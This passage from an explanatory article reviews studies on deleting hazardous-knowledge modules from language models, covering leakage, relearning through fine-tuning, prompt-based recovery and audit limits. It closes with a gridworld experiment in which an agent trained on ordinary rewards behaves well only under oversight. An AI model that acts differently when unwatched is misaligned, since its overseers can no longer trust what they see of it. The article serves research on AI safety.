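Deleting the experts removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The rest was in weights the researchers kept, so an auditor who saw a module labelled "hazardous biology" deleted would have had little reason to be confident that the knowledge was gone. The cleanup lowered the score much further, but ordinary fine-tuning then brought it back to 63.0%, even though the researchers had removed the life-science material from the fine-tuning data.

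Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% result, for which the developer fine-tunes the model with the hazardous experts still attached and deletes them just before release. This is sensible for a developer, but somebody who downloads the released model doesn't have the deleted experts. The rise from 32.4% to 63.0% better shows what fine-tuning by that person could do.

Removal also affected neighbouring subjects. On Intern-S2, another of the models, the version with deleted experts and cleanup scored 68.2% on ten ordinary biology and health subjects, compared with 85.8% for cleanup alone. The two versions differed by only a point on all other subjects. A module's label records which data trained it, but the module may hold much more than the label suggests.

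### Leakage and relearning

Deleting the module assigned to a concept can fail to remove the concept if the training data were wrongly marked or if the concept leaked into other weights. Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for dangerous knowledge. They first trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, to measure how well a model predicts Spanish after seeing a given amount. Then they trained a model with gradient masking but left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unmarked. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.7%.

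If the developer had filtered out the marked Spanish instead, all 144 million unmarked tokens would have taught the model Spanish, so leakage would have been 100%. Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned Spanish from marked text, they also help predict unmarked Spanish, which leaves fewer errors for the other weights to learn from. Shilov and colleagues examined the gradients and found that unmarked Spanish mainly changed the reserved weights, which supports this explanation. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

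Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar advantage in larger models. They gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the same kind of text equally well, so a lower score on a removed subject means better removal. With labels on only half the training data, their method scored 0.60 on removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85. General English helps to predict any text, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of the dangerous knowledge remains. In their experiments on children's stories, a model never trained on a certain topic still scored 0.65 on it.

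Both studies left out labels at random, but real classifiers make systematic mistakes. If a classifier missed every virology text written in Portuguese, a module trained on English papers might not absorb them. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question. They also allow some leakage on purpose. Text on a dangerous subject always updates that subject's module, but in the 800-million-parameter model it also updated the general weights half the time. They allow this because complete isolation makes the model worse at the subject for approved users.

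Relearning tests measure how much training an attacker needs to restore a removed ability. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models until they predicted biology as well as a model with nothing removed:

| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Conventional unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
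| Gradient masking and deletion | 92 million |

The masked model may resist relearning partly because it is slightly worse at everything. A developer can also make relearning harder than filtering alone does. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model at intervals to predict such text badly. For a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical ability then took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. Their method does this without setting aside a module for medicine.

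These tests support a claim such as "Restoring this ability takes at least 50 million tokens with the fine-tuning methods we tried," but they don't show that the ability is gone. Roland and colleagues allowed their attacker only about half a million tokens, and expect that with many more even a filtered model would partly recover. They also point out that larger models fall further behind ordinary models of the same size on removed subjects, but still do better on those subjects than smaller models. An auditor who cares about a fixed level of danger would need to test for that level directly. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

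An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this. In a forum discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, one commenter argues that a developer who controls access to the model could watch for such prompts, and that supplying millions of tokens of virology would at least make the attack harder. Neither defence helps much if the model can infer the missing facts.

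### Concepts that nobody chose

Assigned modules exist only for concepts that developers thought of in advance. A developer who sets aside weights for virology and cybersecurity learns nothing from them about other dangers. Leakage and relearning tests don't solve this problem, because each one needs examples of the concept under test. They can show that a virology module failed to contain virology, but not that the developer should have had a module for something else. Absorption helps a little with related concepts. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's activity, that position also came to represent "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words. But a virology module is unlikely to absorb something as unrelated as the ability to commit financial fraud.

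Cloud and colleagues think that controlling a limited set of safety-critical properties might be enough for significant guarantees, even without fully understanding the network. The idea has some merit because anyone making a safety claim has to name a harm, and can often collect examples of it. Deception is harder because researchers have few examples they can label with confidence.

One of their experiments addresses a simple version of that problem. An agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid containing a diamond, which the researchers wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they wanted it to avoid. The training program could tell the two apart only when a square was under oversight, and the agent could see whether it was. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise. With gradient routing, episodes under oversight trained either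 a "diamond" module or a "ghost" module, depending on where the agent ended up, and all other episodes trained the whole network. The researchers then ran the agent with the diamond module alone, and it did better than agents trained by the alternative methods, even when only 1% of the squares were under oversight. They caution that the method works only if what remains after deleting a module still behaves coherently, which is much easier to achieve for an agent with two goals on a small grid than for a language model.
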